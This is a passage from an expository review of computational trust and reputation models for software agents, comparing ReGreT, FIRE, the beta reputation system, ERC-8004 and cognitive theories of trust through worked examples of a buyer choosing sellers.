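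SOCRATE uses "reputation" differently from Repage, separating it from image by whether the sender of an evaluation is known. If a friend tells the buyer, "The seller cheated me", and the buyer knows who sent the message, SOCRATE treats it as an image. If the same message arrives unsigned, SOCRATE treats it as reputation, although it still asserts that the seller is a cheat and does not mention what people say. This differs from the distinction by content, and also from the distinction by source, since the information came from another agent in both cases. Di Tosto, who worked on the same project, uses the distinction by source in the thesis, defining image as direct evaluation and reputation as reported evaluation.

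SOCRATE therefore gives good evidence that anonymity can help a market in which informants may face retaliation. It also shows that this benefit does not require meta-beliefs. A designer could obtain it by deleting the sender's name from every message, even if each agent then merged all the messages it received into one score.

### What a test of the distinction would need

Adding reputation to the Repage experiments changed several things at once. Buyers gained a second type of message, a way to speak without taking responsibility, more information overall and a separate place to store some of it. Two further markets, neither included in the comparisons in *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments*, would help separate these effects. In one, buyers would exchange unsigned images, as the firms in SOCRATE do. In the other, they would exchange images and reputations but combine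 both into one number on arrival. If the first did as well as the market with reputation, anonymity would be enough to explain the gain. If the second did as well, agents would not need to store the two separately, at least for choosing sellers.

Most of the researchers who ran these simulations had also developed the theory or the software. eRep's *Publishable Final Activity Report* (2009) lists Paolucci as the project's coordinator and the Spanish institute where Sabater-Mir and Pinyol worked as the partner in charge of its reputation software. The project aimed to produce "theory-driven" guidelines for designers. This overlap does not make the results wrong, but the same people decided what an informant would risk by stating an image and what it could avoid by passing on a reputation, and the predicted advantage depends on those choices.

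The nearest thing to an outside test came from Brazil. In *Effects of reputation communication expressiveness in virtual societies*, Nardin, Brandão, Kira and colleagues (2014) found that in most cases agents evaluate others more accurately when they can communicate about reputation in a more expressive language. The study applied a new statistical method to experiments that had already been analysed, without new runs, and confirmed the earlier conclusion. Giardini and colleagues cite it as a comparison of Repage with other models. A more expressive language would let an agent say whether it is giving its own opinion or repeating talk, but it can also convey other details, and the overall benefit does not show which of these mattered.

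Other later work tests related questions. *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (2016), by Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, again including Paolucci, reports web experiments in which people treated a low reputation as a sign of untrustworthiness even though they could not see exactly what it was based on. The model in *Reputation or personal experience?* comes closer to keeping two evaluations apart, because an individual deciding whether to cooperate consults both what a partner has done to that individual and what other people think of the partner. But neither evaluation covers talk that people repeat without believing it.

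## ReGreT and FIRE: own experience and others' reports combined into one trust value

ReGreT and the later model FIRE both sort an agent's information about a target by source, then combine it into one estimate of how the target will behave, which their designers call trust. Like most reputation models for agents, they do not represent talk that nobody endorses.

### How ReGreT weighs experience against reports

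A ReGreT agent stores the outcome of each deal, meaning the contract and what actually happened. It compares the two and records an impression between −1 and 1. In his monograph on the system, Sabater bases the impression on the difference in value between what the agent received and what the contract promised, so goods of exactly the promised quality produce an impression of 0 and only better goods produce a positive one.

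The agent's direct trust in a seller is the average of its impressions, with more weight on recent deals. If *tᵢ* is the time of deal *i* on the system's clock, the simplest version is

direct trust = Σᵢ *tᵢ* × impressionᵢ / Σᵢ *tᵢ*.

ReGreT also computes how reliable this average is, from the number of deals and how consistent they were. The number part is sin(π*n*/(2*m*)), where *n* is the number of deals so far and *m* is the number after which more deals no longer make the opinion firmer. It rises from 0 to 1 at *m* deals and then stays there. The consistency part is one minus the average distance of the impressions from direct trust. ReGreT multiplies the two parts, but in the first version of the model, *REGRET*, Sabater and Sierra took their weighted average. A single deal could then look fairly reliable, because one impression cannot differ from its own average. With equal weights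 and *m* = 10, one deal has a reliability of 0.58 under the old rule and 0.16 under the new one.

The buyer then consults witnesses, each of which sends two numbers: its trust in the seller and how reliable it thinks that value is. To avoid counting the same information many times, Sabater groups agents that often deal with one another and has the buyer question only the best-placed members of each group.

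The buyer then judges each witness's credibility. If it can, it compares the witness's earlier reports with its own experience of the same targets, counting only comparisons in which both the buyer and the witness had good grounds for their opinions. Otherwise, it relies on rules about social relations. A witness that cooperates closely or competes fiercely with the seller gets very low credibility. If the buyer knows nothing about the witness, it sets credibility to 0.5.

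Witness reputation is the average of the witnesses' reports, weighted by credibility. The weights always add up to one, so a lone witness determines the value even if its honesty is doubtful. Its low credibility affects only the reliability of the result. For each witness, that reliability is the lower of the witness's credibility and the reliability it stated.

Reports may be missing or unreliable, so ReGreT has substitutes. Neighbourhood reputation judges the seller by the company it keeps, which Sabater openly calls prejudice. System reputation judges it by its role or the firm it belongs to, and a default value covers the agent that knows nothing. Each substitute gets only the weight that the better sources leave over. The final step is

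trust = *d* × direct trust + (1 − *d*) × reputation,

where *d* is the reliability of direct trust.

The buyer from the earlier example can work this out by hand. To make its five orders count as good, let each have turned out somewhat better than agreed, with an impression of 0.6. Direct trust is then 0.6. With *m* = 10, its reliability is sin(45°) = 0.71, and no inconsistency reduces it. The friend who complained reports −0.8 with a reliability of 0.9, and the buyer has no basis for judging her, so her credibility is 0.5. Witness reputation is −0.8 with a reliability of 0.5. The buyer has nothing to go on for the first two substitutes, so the other half of the weight goes to the default, which is 0 here, and the seller's reputation comes to −0.4. The final value is

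0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × (−0.4) = 0.31.

Before its first order, the buyer's trust would have been −0.4, based entirely on the friend's report. After ten such orders it would be 0.6, and the friend's report would have no weight. A ReGreT agent with a long and consistent record of good deals therefore ignores warnings from others. If the seller starts cheating its other customers, the buyer will find out only when the seller cheats it too.

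### FIRE's four sources

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, kept ReGreT's idea of direct trust but thought most of the rest hard to use. ReGreT depends on maps of who cooperates and competes with whom, and its designers do not explain how an agent would get them. Huynh and colleagues also objected to how ReGreT discounts old deals. Under the formula above, a deal at time 2 gets twice the weight of a deal at time 1, but a deal at time 1,002 gets almost the same weight as one at time 1,001, though the gap is the same.

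Their model, FIRE, uses four sources of information.

| Source | Name in FIRE | Default coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own dealings with the target | Interaction trust | 2 |
| Rules about roles, such as expecting honesty from agents with the same owner | Role-based trust | 2 |
| Ratings that the evaluator collects from witnesses | Witness reputation | 1 |
| Ratings from past customers that the target itself presents | Certified reputation | 0.5 |

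To find witnesses, an agent asks two acquaintances, who either send their ratings of the target or name two others to ask. The search continues for up to five steps. FIRE also introduced certified reputation, in which a seller collects signed ratings from its customers and shows them to the next one, as a job applicant shows references. This source has the lowest coefficient because a seller will show only its best ratings.

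FIRE treats all four sources alike. For each source *K*, let *vᵢ* be the ratings, from −1 to 1, and *ωᵢ* their weights. With the default settings, a rating loses half its weight every five rounds (for the role rules, the weight is instead how firmly the agent holds the rule). The value of the source and its reliability are

*T_K* = Σᵢ *ωᵢvᵢ* / Σᵢ *ωᵢ*

*ρ_K* = (1 − 0.5^(Σᵢ *ωᵢ*)) × (1 − *D_K*/2),

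where *D_K* is the average distance of the ratings from *T_K*, weighted in the same way. One fresh rating gives a reliability of 0.5, and two that agree give 0.75. With *W_K* as the coefficient from the table, the overall trust value is

*T* = Σ *W_Kρ_KT_K* / Σ *W_Kρ_K*.

For the same buyer, treat all ratings as fresh. Five ratings of 0.6 have a reliability of 0.97, so interaction trust gets a weight of 2 × 0.97 = 1.94. The friend's single rating of −0.8 has a reliability of 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.5. The result is

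(1.94 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1.94 + 0.5) = 0.31,

the same as in ReGreT. If the seller now shows two references of 0.9 each, the value rises to 0.39.

The models agree at five orders only by coincidence. With the friend's complaint held fixed and no references, their trust values change quite differently as the buyer's own experience grows.

| Own orders, each rated 0.6 | Trust in ReGreT | Trust in FIRE |
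|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

When the friend's rating is the only evidence, FIRE uses it unchanged but attaches a low reliability to the result, whereas ReGreT dilutes it with the default. After ten orders, ReGreT gives the friend's rating no weight, while FIRE still gives it a fifth. If many witnesses agreed with her, together they would have a third of the weight in FIRE, however much experience the buyer had. A FIRE agent can therefore respond to a warning about a seller that has always treated it well, but a campaign of false reports can also sway it. Huynh and colleagues assumed that all agents report honestly and included no defence against lies.

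Huynh and colleagues define trust, as Gambetta did, as a subjective probability, but FIRE computes an expected rating on a scale from −1 to 1. Both are estimates. A separate rule uses the estimates to choose a seller, and sometimes picks one for which the agent has no trust value so that the agent can learn about more of the market.

### What the FIRE experiment measured

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of a single service: 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each transaction gave a consumer a gain between −10 and 10. The agents were placed on the surface of a sphere, and a provider's service got worse the farther a consumer was outside its normal range, so two honest consumers could have different experiences of the same provider.

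One group of 500 consumers used FIRE, another chose providers at random, and a third used SPORAS, an older system in which a central service updates one public reputation for each provider from everyone's ratings. The random group did worst. By the fifth transaction, FIRE users gained 5.06 on average and SPORAS users 3.53, and FIRE stayed about two points ahead from then on. After ten rounds, FIRE also used only about three ratings for each evaluation, while SPORAS used nearly sixteen.

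Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models weight ratings from different sources. FIRE gives more weight to a consumer's own experience, which suits a market where quality depends on the consumer's location, while SPORAS treats all ratings alike. If they are right, the experiment is good evidence for keeping own experience separate from reports, at least until the final sum. But another of their experiments, with the same mix of providers, points to a different cause for the early lead. It compared a group using FIRE without certified references to a group using FIRE with them.

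| Average gain per transaction | 1st | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
| Second run: FIRE without certified references | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| Second run: FIRE with certified references | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

Without references, FIRE users were still behind the SPORAS users of the first run after ten transactions, although they too gave their own experience double weight. The comparison is rough because it spans two experiments, but the gap at the fifth transaction is more than three points. FIRE was fast because providers handed over their references on request, so a new customer did not have to search for witnesses. The explanation by source may still hold for later transactions, when consumers have more experience of their own. A direct test would run FIRE twice, once with its usual coefficients and once with all ratings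 pooled equally.

(Huynh and colleagues also state that FIRE was ahead from the first transaction, but by their own figures SPORAS was slightly ahead at that point.)

The advantage held when all providers were good, all ordinary or all bad. It disappeared when all were erratic, since their past behaviour carried no information about the future. FIRE also coped with changing markets, including one where providers could suddenly switch type. None of these runs included a lying witness or a forged reference, so they don't show how FIRE would do in the kind of market simulated in the Repage experiments.

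### One formula that goes by both names

A still simpler model shows how little the name of the result depends on the calculation. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, count good and bad outcomes. After *r* good and *s* bad ones, the expected chance that the next will be good is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 come from the starting assumption that every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With no evidence the formula gives 0.5, and after seven good outcomes and one bad it gives 8/10 = 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible chance of success is, given the counts. An agent updates by adding one to *r* or *s*. The counts need not be whole numbers, so a half-satisfactory deal can add 0.5 to each, and a designer can shrink old counts at every step so that they gradually lose influence.

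The formula does not depend on whose outcomes are counted. Jøsang and Ismail let the counts come from "an agent (or collection of agents)" and combine two sources by adding their counts. The next example returns to the buyer and adds eight invented reports from other customers.

| Outcomes counted | Good | Bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own | 5 | 0 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Other customers' | 2 | 6 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
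| Both | 7 | 6 | 8/15 = 0.53 |

Jøsang and Ismail would call any of these figures the seller's reputation. TRAVOS, a model that Huynh and colleagues describe, applies the same mathematics to an agent's own dealings and calls the result trust. The agent asks witnesses only when it has too little experience to be confident, and their reports also go into the trust value. An author who sorts by source would call a figure based on the agent's own dealings trust or image and one based on others' reports reputation, but would have no obvious name for a figure that combines the two.

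Jøsang and Ismail do allow for unreliable informants, by shrinking their counts. Let the buyer have found the friend's advice good eight times and never bad, and let her now report six bad deals with the seller. Their formula turns the six into

2 × 8 × 6 / (2 × (6 + 2) + 2 × 8) = 3

bad outcomes. If the buyer had no record of her advice, the six would turn into zero. ReGreT gives a stranger the benefit of the doubt and the beta system gives it no hearing, and both still call the outcome reputation.

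Some authors use "reputation" even for what an agent learns entirely by itself. A 2002 typology by Lik Mui and colleagues divides reputation into direct reputation, which comes from the evaluator's own encounters and observations, and indirect reputation, which comes from prior beliefs, the target's group or word of mouth. LIAR, a model by Laurent Vercouter and Guillaume Muller, also has one kind of reputation based on an agent's direct interactions and others based on recommendations. In ReGreT, Sabater and Sierra first called the average of an agent's own impressions "subjective reputation", but Sabater later called practically the same quantity "direct trust". *Reputation*, a 2018 review of such models by Taylor, Barakat and colleagues, follows the later convention, in which trust comes from direct experience and reputation from witnesses.

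Labels on whole models are no more consistent. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) lists each model under the label its creators gave it. Schillo and colleagues' model and Sen and Sajja's both use direct interaction, direct observation and witness reports, but the first is listed as a trust model and the second as a reputation model. FIRE and LIAR are listed as both, and Mui and colleagues' model only as a reputation model. An earlier survey by Balke and colleagues had proposed classifying models that use witness reports as reputation models and the rest as trust models. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir call this rule very questionable. Under it, ReGreT and FIRE would be reputation models even though the number they produce is called trust.

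### What a single number hides

The names matter because the final number can leave out information a buyer needs. Suppose a buyer applies the beta formula to its own experience and others' reports together. Seller A has delivered to the buyer five times and failed five times. Seller B has delivered to the buyer five times out of five, but other customers report five failures. Both sellers have five good outcomes and five bad ones, so both score 6/12 = 0.5.

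In the first section's example, paying in advance made sense only if the chance of delivery was above 0.8, so the buyer should prepay neither seller. But it has good reason to investigate seller B. If the five reports were invented by a competitor, B's score rises to 0.86, and a prepaid order goes from an expected loss of 37.5 to an expected profit of about 7. There are no reports on seller A to check, since the buyer saw A's failures itself. An agent that has kept only the score of 0.5 cannot tell which seller is worth investigating.

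The loss gets worse when agents pass their numbers on. Another customer, who has already heard the five complaints about seller B, asks the buyer for its opinion. If the buyer has kept its own experience separate, it answers "five good", and the customer's estimate rises to 0.5. If the buyer has only pooled counts, it answers "five good, five bad", and the customer counts the complaints twice and arrives at 6/17, or 0.35. Jøsang and Ismail state that their rule requires independent sources, but an agent that receives pooled counts cannot check whether they are independent.

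ReGreT can make this error because its witnesses send their overall trust values, which already include what they heard from others. Questioning only a few well-placed agents reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. FIRE's witnesses send ratings of deals they took part in, so a complaint enters the calculation as one agent's experience. Sorting information by source has this advantage whatever each source is called.

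Both models keep their records. A ReGreT agent has one database of its own deals and another of what it has been told, and could use them to distinguish seller A from seller B. Merging loses information only when the agent acts on the final value alone or passes that value on. SPORAS updates a running score and discards the individual ratings, so no one can later recover the ratings behind it.

Neither database can store a rumour that the buyer doesn't believe. A ReGreT witness can report how far it trusts the seller, but not that people call the seller a cheat. The buyer has to record the rumour as the speaker's own opinion or drop it.

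There is still a strong case for merging. A buyer choosing one seller out of a hundred needs to rank them, and any consistent ranking amounts to a single scale, even if it draws on a dozen separate records. Agents using FIRE chose among known providers by one number and went from a small loss on their first transaction to a gain of more than 5 by their fifth. A single number is also easier to learn from. If each of FIRE's four sources could take five levels, an agent that treated every combination separately would have 5⁴ = 625 situations to learn about, most of which would come up too rarely to learn from. With one five-level score, it would have only five. People also find one number easier to handle, which is why Jøsang and Ismail convert their curves into a single rating for human users.

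Huynh and colleagues also object that a single score hides differences that matter to customers. For example, one news provider may always be accurate but slow, while another is fast but sometimes wrong, and which is better depends on the customer. ReGreT and FIRE therefore keep a separate value for each aspect of the service. ReGreT can then combine these values using weights that each agent sets for itself, such as 0.3 each for price and quality and 0.2 each for speed and correct quantities. The designers thus took more care to preserve differences between aspects of a seller's behaviour than differences between kinds of evidence about it, probably because the importance of each aspect depends on the customer's needs, whereas they expected weights to account for the differences in evidence.

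### When agents with different models exchange ratings

In an open system, the buyer may use ReGreT, the friend FIRE and a third customer the beta system. If the buyer asks each for the seller's "reputation", an agent built on Mui and colleagues' typology may answer from its own experience, while one that follows Taylor and colleagues will leave it out. The same score can also mean different things in different systems. Jøsang and Ismail's beta ratings can run from −1 to 1, like ReGreT's, but a seller that always delivers exactly what it promised gets 0 in ReGreT and approaches 1 in the beta system, if the customer counts each delivery as good. A beta user who takes ReGreT's 0 to mean equal numbers of failures and successes would avoid a perfectly reliable seller.

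One remedy is a common ontology, a shared list of concepts with agreed definitions. Each model then needs only one translator, to and from the shared terms, so ten models need ten translators instead of one for each of the 45 pairs. SOARI, an architecture by Luis Nardin, Anarosa Brandão and their colleagues, puts this translation in a service outside the agent, so designers can leave the agent's own model unchanged. Their finding in favour of more expressive languages comes from the same line of research. However, a translator can only pass on distinctions that the sender made, so translating a SPORAS score does not separate it into accounts of experience and hearsay.

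Two agents may share a vocabulary, and so agree that a rating describes quality, but still disagree about what counts as good. ReGreT and TRAVOS respond to such disagreement by trusting the witness less, and Sabater concludes that a witness whose reports differ greatly from the agent's own experience is lying. In FIRE's spherical market, that conclusion would often be wrong, because a distant consumer really does receive worse service.

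Andrew Koster and colleagues proposed translating such a witness's ratings instead of discounting them, a method they call trust alignment. An agent compares its own evaluations with the other agent's for targets they both know, learns how the two are related, and uses this to interpret the other agent's evaluations of targets it doesn't know itself. Suppose the friend rates four sellers −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the buyer rates the same sellers 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The friend is stricter by 0.4 each time, so the buyer can read her complaint of −0.8 as −0.4, and the trust value it computes with FIRE rises from 0.31 to 0.39. Real differences are seldom so regular. If the friend is strict about delays but lenient about quality, the buyer also has to know what each rating was about. The method also needs targets that both agents know, which newcomers lack.

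AI agents that trade across company boundaries raise the same questions, and one proposed standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), leaves users to answer most of them. It describes three public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, for agents' identities, their reputation and independent checks of their work. In this first draft, the reputation registry records only that a given client may rate a given provider. Each client publishes its ratings in its own files, with one entry per rating, and De Rossi and colleagues expect outside services to compute scores from them.

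This resembles FIRE's certified references but improves on them, because the provider cannot show only its favourable ratings. It authorises the client's feedback when it accepts the task, before it knows how the client will rate it, and the client keeps the rating. However, a client can let its file disappear, and De Rossi and colleagues list incentives to keep such data available among possible future additions.

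The interface has since changed so that clients submit a value with descriptive tags through the registry itself. Ethernal, a company that makes blockchain tools, describes the lack of an official score as the design's most consequential choice. *erc8004*, a software library for the standard documented on docs.rs, has one function that retrieves individual feedback entries and another that returns a summary. Anyone who wants the summary must name the clients whose feedback should count. This rule defends against Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many false identities and uses them to praise itself.

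So the registry keeps individual ratings, and group summaries exist only for groups that someone has asked about. Two buyers who name different clients can get different summaries of the same seller. Neither summary is a reputation in Conte and Paolucci's sense, because it combines the ratings clients reported and leaves out what people say about the seller. Both are reputation under the distinction by source, and a buyer can exclude its own ratings by leaving itself off the list of clients.

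The buyer must also work out whose behaviour the ratings describe. In the later specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's registration is a token that its owner can transfer, so a seller with five good ratings may have changed owners since it earned them.

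## Is trust an estimate, a state of mind or a willingness to be vulnerable?

ReGreT and FIRE output an estimate of how a seller will behave, and their designers call this estimate trust. Some researchers object that an estimate is not trust until the agent is willing to act on it. Others hold that trust consists of the beliefs about the seller that lead to the estimate. A designer has to choose among these definitions, at least implicitly, because the choice determines what the agent must store about a seller and which part of the program must account for the stakes.

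### From an estimate to a willingness

Authors who treat trust as a probability usually cite Gambetta. In the fuller wording that Castelfranchi and Falcone quote, trusting someone means thinking that the probability of helpful, or at least harmless, behaviour is "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation". An estimate of 0.8 therefore counts as trust only if it reaches some threshold. With Michael Bacharach, Gambetta also proposed a stricter definition, under which you trust someone only if relying on them gives them a selfish reason to let you down. A seller paid in advance has such a reason, since it could keep the money and send nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that partners in a joint plan trust each other even when neither would gain by failing.

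Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, separated trust from the judgements that lead to it. In their model, a truster judges the other party's ability, its benevolence (whether it means the truster well) and its integrity (whether it keeps to principles the truster accepts). These judgements, together with the truster's general readiness to trust people, produce trust, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party whether or not the truster can monitor it. The truster then weighs this willingness against the risk it sees in the situation and acts if the willingness is greater. The truster is exposed only once it acts.

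Harrison McKnight and Norman Chervany's 1996 typology separates the belief that the other party is competent, honest, benevolent and predictable from the intention to depend on it in a given situation and from the behaviour of depending on it. Staab and Muller divide trust in the same way, into belief, intention and act. In 2007, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd distinguished reliability trust, which is Gambetta's probability, from decision trust, which is McKnight and Chervany's intention to depend on someone with a feeling of relative security, even though things may go badly.

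McKnight and Chervany's trusting intention concerns a particular situation, so a larger possible loss can reduce it. Mayer and colleagues instead treat the possible loss as perceived risk, which is separate from trust, so a person may refuse a dangerous request from someone they trust as much as ever.

### The same estimate with a small and a large loss

Suppose the buyer puts the chance of delivery at 0.8 and can resell whatever arrives for one and a half times what it paid. It has 1,100 in all and is considering a small order for 10 and a large one for 1,000, both prepaid. Both are profitable on average, but losing 1,000 would nearly ruin the buyer. Decision theorists represent this by giving each extra unit of money less value the more the buyer already has. A common choice is the logarithm, under which halving the buyer's money hurts as much as doubling it helps. The large order then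 has an expected value of

0.8 × ln 1,600 + 0.2 × ln 100 = 6.82,

which is less than ln 1,100 = 7.00, the value of keeping the money. The buyer would do as well with a certain 919.

| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of delivery | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Possible gain | 5 | 500 |
| Possible loss | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average gain | 2 | 200 |
| Certain total that the buyer would value equally | 1,102 | 919 |
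| Decision of a buyer with 1,100 | Pay | Refuse |

A buyer with 100,000 and the same estimate would also place the large order. Reliability trust is 0.8 in every case, but the poorer buyer has decision trust only for the small order. Its estimate, the amounts at stake and the value it puts on money explain its willingness, without a separate factor called trust.

### Marsh's score and threshold

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, built the comparison between trust and a bar into a model for artificial agents. The model has three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's readiness to trust anyone it meets, general trust is its trust in a particular agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent for a particular task. Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, for instance, but not to fly the plane. The values run from −1 up to, but not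 including, 1, because Marsh thinks that trusting someone completely would mean not considering them at all, and that trust requires consideration. The main formula is

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust.

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much the agent thinks the situation matters. Winning at dice in Las Vegas has great utility but little importance, because no rational player expects to win. The agent cooperates if situational trust exceeds a cooperation threshold, which can vary by agent and situation. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter in eCampusOntario's online textbook on this model, reduces the decision to comparing how much trust you have with how much you need.

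Situational trust can be higher for the large order, which the buyer ought to refuse, than for the small one. Suppose general trust in the seller is 0.8. If the small order has a utility and an importance of 0.1 each, situational trust is 0.008. If the large order has a utility of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5, situational trust is 0.32, forty times as high. Only a higher threshold can then make the buyer more cautious about the large order. Marsh makes the threshold rise with importance, but importance also raises situational trust, so it may not affect the decision much.

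Negative values cause another problem. If the buyer distrusts the seller (−0.5) and expects a very important deal to harm it (utility −0.5, importance 1), the two minus signs cancel and situational trust is +0.25. Marsh calls such behaviour Machiavellian and notes that an agent could instead refuse to cooperate whenever either value is negative. The thesis also describes trust values as subjective probabilities of trustworthy behaviour, although a probability cannot be negative. Marsh later wrote in *Can We See It?* that trust "isn't a probabilistic notion".

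### Trust as a set of beliefs

For Castelfranchi and Falcone, only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust. The buyer must want something, such as the goods. It must believe that the seller can supply them (competence) and will do so (disposition), and that it needs the seller or is at least better off relying on it (dependence). If the seller is also an agent with goals and beliefs, the buyer must also believe that the seller intends to deliver, will not change its mind and knows that it can deliver. A buyer that holds these beliefs and accepts the risk delegates, meaning that it makes the seller's action part of its own plan. An image in Conte and Paolucci's sense could supply the beliefs about competence and disposition, but dependence also concerns the buyer's own needs and alternatives.

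The degree of trust comes from how certain the buyer is of each belief:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence.

Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the post is running. A buyer that is 95% sure of each of the four points has a degree of trust of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the four are independent, which is doubtful, since a seller that is bad at its job may also give up sooner. The result is a number between 0 and 1, much like Gambetta's probability, but the agent also knows how it arose.

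Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, put this account into formal logic as part of the French research project ForTrust, with Castelfranchi as one of the co-authors. Let *i* be the truster, *j* the trustee, *α* an action and *φ* the truster's goal, and read ∧ as "and". Occurrent trust is trust that *j* will act here and now:

OccTrust(*i*, *j*, *α*, *φ*) = Goal(*i*, *φ*) ∧ Believes(*i*, Can(*j*, *α*) ∧ Achieves(*j*, *α*, *φ*) ∧ Intends(*j*, *α*)).

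The buyer has the goal of possessing the goods. It believes that the seller is capable of sending them, that sending them will achieve the goal, and that the seller intends to send them now.

Between orders the buyer wants nothing, so it has no occurrent trust in the seller. It may still think that the seller would deliver if it placed an order, and Herzig and colleagues call this dispositional trust:

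DispTrust(*i*, *j*, *α*, *φ*) = PotentialGoal(*i*, *φ*) ∧ Believes(*i*, CanIf(*j*, *α*) ∧ AchievesIf(*j*, *α*, *φ*) ∧ IntendsIf(*j*, *α*)).

A potential goal is one that the buyer does not rule out having some day. The other terms are conditional versions of those in occurrent trust. For example,

IntendsIf(*j*, *α*) = Henceforth(*κ* → Intends(*j*, *α*))

means that from now on, whenever condition *κ* holds, the seller will intend to send the goods. The condition might be that the seller believes the buyer has ordered and paid. If the buyer comes to want the goods and believes that all the conditions hold, its dispositional trust becomes occurrent.

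The logic specifies what the buyer must believe, but it leaves out risk. Belief is all or nothing, so the logic cannot represent an estimate of 0.8. A seller that can send the goods and intends to will send them, or at least try, so a buyer with occurrent trust simply expects them to arrive. Castelfranchi and Falcone, however, hold that trust is never certainty. Lorini and Robert Demolombe had already proposed a version with degrees of trust in 2008.

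### Can language models supply the beliefs?

An agent of this kind also needs a way to find out what others intend and can do. Debnath et al. say symbolic programs often fail at this in changing, uncontrolled settings, so in 2025 they tested whether language models could judge trust from conversations. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Gemma 2 a definition of trust based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, and five invented conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. The models had to identify each person's goals and assess their willingness, competence and sense of security, and the level of trust between the two. Debnath et al. scored the answers from 0 to 3 by how well they agreed with the first author's answers, and published scores for two of the conversations.

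In the first conversation, GPT-4o agreed fully with the first author on everything except willingness, where it scored 2. It also made up the detail that the professor had asked for a clear methodological approach. By the fourth conversation, Alex had missed a second deadline, and the first author judged the level of trust to be low. GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma scored 3 for the level of trust, and Mixtral scored 1. GPT-4o scored only 1 on security.

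In a second task, the models played a supervisor or an applicant and planned how to win the other's trust. As the supervisor, GPT-4o proposed a video call, copies of recent papers and introductions to current students. The plans were sensible, but Debnath et al. did not test them on anyone.

The scores are weak evidence of how reliable the models are, because they rest on one person's answers to a few conversations, and all four models are now old. The prompt also defines trust as a belief, a decision and an action all at once, so a "level of trust" could refer to any of them. In the last conversation, Alex gives up the PhD for a job in industry. GPT-4o called the trust between Alex and the professor strained and suggested ways to repair it. On Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, one would first have to ask what the professor still trusts Alex to do, since the professor no longer depends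 on Alex for any research. GPT-4o seems to have assessed the general state of the relationship instead. None of the tasks required a model to risk anything on its assessment.

### Does trust add anything to probability and utility?

Williamson called calculative trust "a contradiction in terms". Williamson argued that traders who rely on one another are weighing hazards, safeguards and benefits, and that economists should call this calculation. In this view, trust, if it exists at all, belongs to relationships between family, friends and lovers, and using the word for commerce is misleading. By this standard, ReGreT and FIRE are models of risk, and the buyer that calculates whether to prepay is not trusting the seller.

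Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word "trust" is redundant if trust is only a subjective probability, but they deny that it is only that. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, identifies the assumption at issue, that an agent's subjective probabilities capture every belief relevant to its decision.

One argument against starting from a probability concerns a father who is worried because his daughter is going out with a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son about the boy's upbringing, character and morals, rather than the probability that the boy will attack her. He has no interest in the colour of the boy's car. A theory that starts from the probability cannot explain why facts about the boy's character should change it but the colour of his car should not.

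Their other main argument is that agents need to know why a probability is low before they can do anything about it. Suppose the earlier order, which costs 100 and is worth 125 on arrival, can be placed with either of two sellers that each deliver with probability 0.8. Seller A is honest, but the post loses a fifth of its parcels. Seller B's parcels always arrive, but a fifth of the time it keeps the money and sends nothing. Prepaying either seller brings an average gain of zero. If the buyer hires a perfectly reliable courier for 5, its average gain rises to 20 with seller A, but it loses 5 on average with seller B, because the courier does not prevent the cheating. A buyer that has stored only 0.8 for each seller cannot tell when to hire the courier.

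A decision theorist can reply that "order with the courier" is a separate option with its own probability of success, 1 for seller A and 0.8 for seller B. Given those two numbers, the buyer needs only probability and utility to choose correctly. This reply accounts for the choice, but the buyer can work out the new probabilities only if it knows what causes each seller's failures. The argument therefore works against programs that keep one number per seller, but not against decision theory itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone use decision-theoretic reasoning themselves when they say that a truster should stop investigating once further evidence is no longer worth gathering.

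They also claim that an agent may rely on one party and not on another even when the overall probability of success is the same. A buyer might accept a 20% risk of lost post but not a 20% risk of fraud. Decision theory can allow for this if being cheated is a worse outcome than being unlucky. If losing 100 to a cheat feels like losing 120, prepaying seller B has an expected value of 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 120 = −4, while prepaying seller A still breaks even. However, adjusting the utilities after seeing each choice can fit almost any behaviour, so it predicts very little. Predicting which risks a buyer will refuse still requires studying how it thinks about the people it deals with.

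The two sides differ more clearly over very large losses. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, the agent refuses to risk damage above a set limit, however unlikely the failure and however large the reward. With a limit of 500, the buyer would turn down the order for 1,000 even if only one such order in a million failed. An agent that maximises expected utility would accept if failure were unlikely enough, as long as the loss is finite. The strict limit is hard to defend as a general account of sensible behaviour, because anyone who applied it to the risk of death could never cross a road. It makes more sense as a safeguard for a program, whose estimate of one in a million may be badly wrong.

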